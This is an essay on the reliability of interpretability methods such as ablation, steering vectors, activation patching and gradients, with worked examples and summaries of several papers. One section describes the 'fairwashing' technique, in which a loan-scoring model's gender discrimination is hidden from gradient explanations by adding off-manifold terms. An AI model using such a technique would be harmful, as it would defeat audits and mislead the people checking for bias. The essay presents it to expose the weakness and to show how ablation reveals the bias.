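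To check that steering didn't disturb other information, the researchers calculated first-order Sobol indices for the other parts of the loan application, such as credit history. Steering changed the largest indices by no more than 0.01, so the model still weighed those factors in about the same way. But the vector may also contain information other than gender. For example, it could make every applicant seem slightly better employed and lower every predicted risk by the same amount. Such a uniform shift wouldn't change the variance of the outputs, so the Sobol indices would stay the same and the researchers would wrongly attribute the whole effect to gender.

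## Are ablation and steering themselves sound tests of reliance?

Ablation and steering measure the exact effect of an intervention, so they are the right standard for judging a gradient's prediction of that effect. But whether the effect shows that the model normally uses a concept depends on what value the experimenter substitutes, whether the model ever produces the resulting activation, and how the experimenter chose the direction.

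### What ablation and steering can each show

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component, and steering tests whether a direction can produce an effect. Suppose the output is ck + 3u, where c is the strength of a concept and, in normal runs, k is always 1 and u is always 0. Setting k to zero removes everything c contributes, so a researcher who used only ablation might conclude that k represents the concept, although k carries no information about it. Adding 1 to u raises the output by 3, which might lead a researcher who used only steering to conclude that the model uses u, although ablating u changes nothing because it is already 0.

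The derivative has the same weakness as steering. The slope for u is 3 on every input, even though u never varies.

Joshi and colleagues describe both mistakes. Researchers often call a set of components "the mechanism" for a behaviour because patching it changes the output. That result shows only that changing these components is enough to shift the output. Other components might do the same, and the behaviour might survive without the ones tested, for example because backups compensate. To test necessity, a researcher has to ask whether the output on a given input would have been different without the component, and state what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues endorse patching in both directions between the original and the altered prompt.

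Being able to steer a behaviour does not establish that the model represents the corresponding concept. A vector that makes a model more polite may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. The evidence that the vector matches a real internal variable is stronger if it also works on different kinds of text, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

Ablating a sparse autoencoder latent can have no effect even when steering with the same latent has a strong one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small artificial network whose features were known. The network stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, with feature A along +d and feature B along −d. A latent with direction +d is active when A is present and inactive when B is. Ablating it therefore has no effect on inputs that contain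 B, but subtracting its direction steers the network strongly towards B. Bal found five such pairs, with ablation effects of exactly zero.

These pairs matter because researchers often match latents to concepts by the angle between their directions and ignore the sign. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 latents matched this way never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

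### Choosing the value for an ablation

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, which is usually zero, the average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt chosen at random (resampling). Suppose c is 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. The table shows the average size of the change in the output for two functions of c.

| Output | Set c to zero | Set c to its mean, 5 | Resample c |
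|---|---|---|---|
| 2c | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| (c − 5)² | 24 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, zero ablation also removes the constant part of c's contribution, while the other two methods test only the part that varies between prompts. If c were 5 on every prompt, zero ablation would still change the output by 10, but the other two would not change it.

In the second row, the output is 1 on every prompt. It would change if c were set to 0 or 5, but no prompt produces either value. Resampling uses only values that occur, so it correctly shows that the output is the same whether c is 4 or 6.

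Whether a gradient agrees with ablation can depend on which ablation is used. For an output of (c − 5)², the slope at c = 6 is 2. The first-order estimate of the effect of setting c to its mean of 5 is −2, which has the same sign as the true effect of −1. For setting c to zero, the estimate is −12 but the true effect is +24, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

No choice is correct for every question. If c is 4 when the concept is absent and 6 when it is present, neither 0 nor 5 represents absence. To test reliance on the concept, a researcher should change c from 6 to 4. This requires examples without the concept, which anyone who has trained a CAV already has.

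### Activations that the model never produces

Even a value that occurs naturally can be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swapping single coordinates eventually produces points outside the original shape for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

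Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models. Patching along a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along a learned direction all shifted the distribution of activations by more than the natural variation between samples. The difference between the natural and altered activations is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" when it activates a route that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then change as expected but for the wrong reason, or the intervention may change other behaviour that the experiment doesn't check.

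To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the differences without lowering the intervention's accuracy. But distance alone doesn't separate harmless cases from pernicious ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that any method for separating them is hard to test, because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

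### Gradients that change while the predictions stay the same

A derivative involves only a tiny step, so it stays close to natural activations. But the step can still point in a direction in which the data never vary. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* how to exploit this to hide discrimination.

In one example, a bank scores loan applicants with 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

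| Change in the input | Slope of the original score | Slope of the altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income alone | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax alone | 0 | −1,000 |
| Income, with tax rising by 0.4 as much | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who compares gradient sizes would conclude that the altered score depends almost entirely on financial information. Ablation can mislead in the same way. For an applicant with an income of 1, setting only the tax to zero raises the altered score by 400, although no real applicant could have that combination of income and tax. Changing only the gender from −1 to 1 raises both scores by 1.8, which reveals the discrimination.

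Anders and colleagues prove more generally that if the data occupy only d of the input's D dimensions, one can construct a classifier that matches the original's outputs on the data but has almost any chosen gradient. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the actual and chosen gradients is at most d/D. The proof assumes that d is much smaller than D, as researchers expect for images and many other kinds of data. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues approximate this classifier by training a network to match both the original outputs and the chosen gradients.

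The proof shows that such a classifier exists, not that ordinary training produces one. But ordinary training constrains a network mainly on inputs like its training data, so its slopes in directions where the data don't vary may have little to do with how it handles real inputs. Anders and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the gradient along directions where the data do vary. The last row of the table does this for income. For the same reason, a mean-difference CAV is probably safer than one taken from a classifier's weights.

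### The dispute over dormant pathways

In patching, the experimenter can also copy only one direction of an activation. If a is the activation on the original prompt, Δ the difference between the two prompts' activations, and d a direction of length one, the patched activation is

a + (d · Δ) d

The dot product measures how much the two activations differ along d, and the multiplication writes this difference back along d. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains d so that the patched model gives the answer that fits the other prompt.

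*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can get its value from one part of the activation and change the output through another. Its smallest example turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third numbers, so the output is always x. The first number is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

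If x is 1 for the original input and 5 for the other, copying the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which also has an output of 5. This copying takes the difference in the disconnected number and adds part of it to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the names task, searching for the direction that encodes the order of the two names. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

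| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

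Patching along the learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching along this direction created a pathway instead of revealing an existing one. They consider the learned direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation, partly because further experiments on the known circuit supported it.

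The last row is good evidence for gradients. Makelov and colleagues computed that row's direction from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, without training it on the effect of patching. They expected it to work for large changes because the scores are almost linear in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a correct direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations can naturally vary along directions that the later layers ignore. In the small example, they remove the disconnected part of the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to their calculation, patching along this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so (0, 0, 1) would fail the test even though Makelov and colleagues consider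 it correct.

That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If the vector is rescaled to length one, it gives the full effect. But removing the disconnected part of the supposedly illusory direction leaves a vector on the same line, which also gives the full effect after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the activation swaps the directions' roles.

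Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they see as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that closes almost half of the gap is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. In a second experiment, on factual statements, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

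The objection to the second experiment is convincing, but the MLP result still shows that a direction can have an effect that the whole component lacks. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the MLP really contains two signals that normally cancel, because a similar direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate. Even if it did, the cancellation would leave the MLP with little net influence on the answer in normal runs.

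### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can exceed the whole. If w is the gradient of the output, the first-order effects are

whole activation: w · Δ

direction d only: (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions have a negative total effect.

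Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole change has an effect of 1. The first coordinate accounts for all of it and the second for none, because the second doesn't differ between the prompts. Now split the same activation along the direction halfway between Δ and w, and the direction perpendicular to it:

| Direction | w · d | d · Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.924, 0.383) | 1.307 | 0.924 | 1.207 |
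| (−0.383, 0.924) | 0.541 | −0.383 | −0.207 |
| Sum | | | 1.000 |

Patching along the first direction has more effect than patching the whole change because it raises the second coordinate by 0.354, which the change of prompt does not raise. Patching along the other direction lowers that coordinate by the same amount. If the gradient were (0, 1), patching the whole activation would have no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w would still have an effect of 0.5. That direction would combine a disconnected part with a dormant one, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

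Training for the largest possible effect also produces the halfway direction. When all prompts share the same gradient direction, the halfway direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in activation. The median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees in the models' two-answer tasks, so one direction could have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

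Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. Just before the output, DAS directions trained this way had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. When the researchers replaced only the loss, with one that is lowest when the directions match the effect of the whole activation, the result was typically within 3 percent of that effect.

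In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small.

One of the larger differences appeared in a film review containing the word "cherished". Patching the whole activation for this word in a middle layer produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the entire review, while patching along the learned direction produced 86 percent. The direction's effect fell to 9 percent when the researchers kept the attention weights fixed at their original values, so it had worked mainly by increasing later layers' attention to the word.

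Directions that don't depend on such training did much better. Summed over locations, the mean difference had 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. So the two directions commonly used to study concepts avoid most of the inflation, but combining them to increase the effect reintroduces it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things beside any learned effect:

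- The effect of patching the whole activation at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
- The ratio of the learned effect to this one. If the ratio is above 1, the excess is not additional evidence that the location matters.
- Whether the whole activation has any effect. If it doesn't, the learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that location.

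They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

The check has a limitation when the question is about a single concept. Suppose two prompts differ in stripes, which raise the output by 3, and in grass, which lowers it by 2. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1, but a direction that isolates stripes should raise it by 3, so the excess would be correct. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether such cancellation explained their results by using sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS still exceeded the whole activation in all 84 combinations, so cancellation between separate concepts was not the main cause there.

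The check also misses some dormant pathways. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the disputed direction has the same effect as the whole activation. Conversely, the residual-stream direction they considered faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation, with a reduction of 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Steering only writes along a direction, so it can't reveal whether the model's activations normally vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its effects don't even determine a unique direction. They use the same approximation as Duan, in which a small strength α changes the logits by αJv. If the matrix of derivatives J maps another vector v₀ to zero, then

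J(v + v₀) = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors have this effect.

The proof assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the concept to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output. It also assumes that the response is linear and that J maps some nonzero vector to zero. The last assumption is the least certain. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than columns, so it may not map any nonzero vector exactly to zero. J also differs between prompts, and it would have to map v₀ to zero on all of them for the two vectors to be exactly equivalent. The argument is more plausible as a claim that many vectors have nearly the same effect.

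Venkatesh and Kurapath tested how much a steering vector's effect changes when a random perpendicular vector of length one is added to it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and used classifiers to rate the resulting text. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they considered anything below 0.2 negligible. In a larger test with 50 random vectors for each trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

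This is weak evidence that the original vectors are interchangeable with very different ones. A vector of length one may be a small addition to a much longer steering vector, and a random direction in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to align with the few that affect a particular trait. The researchers also compared mean differences with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, these two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar ratings, so the text steered with each vector needs to be compared with unsteered text.

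The ambiguity affects derivatives too. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1, 0), so the third number has no effect on the output. The derivative along both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) is 2. If the second vector is scaled to length one, its derivative falls to 0.39. The sign is the same, but comparing sizes would make the second vector's concept look much less important.

Ablation can distinguish these two vectors because its effect also depends on how far the activation extends along each. If the activation is (1, 1, 0), ablating the first vector lowers the output by 2, while ablating the second lowers it by only 0.08. But this difference doesn't show which vector represents the concept. To find out, a researcher has to compare the vectors with how activations change when only the concept changes in the input.
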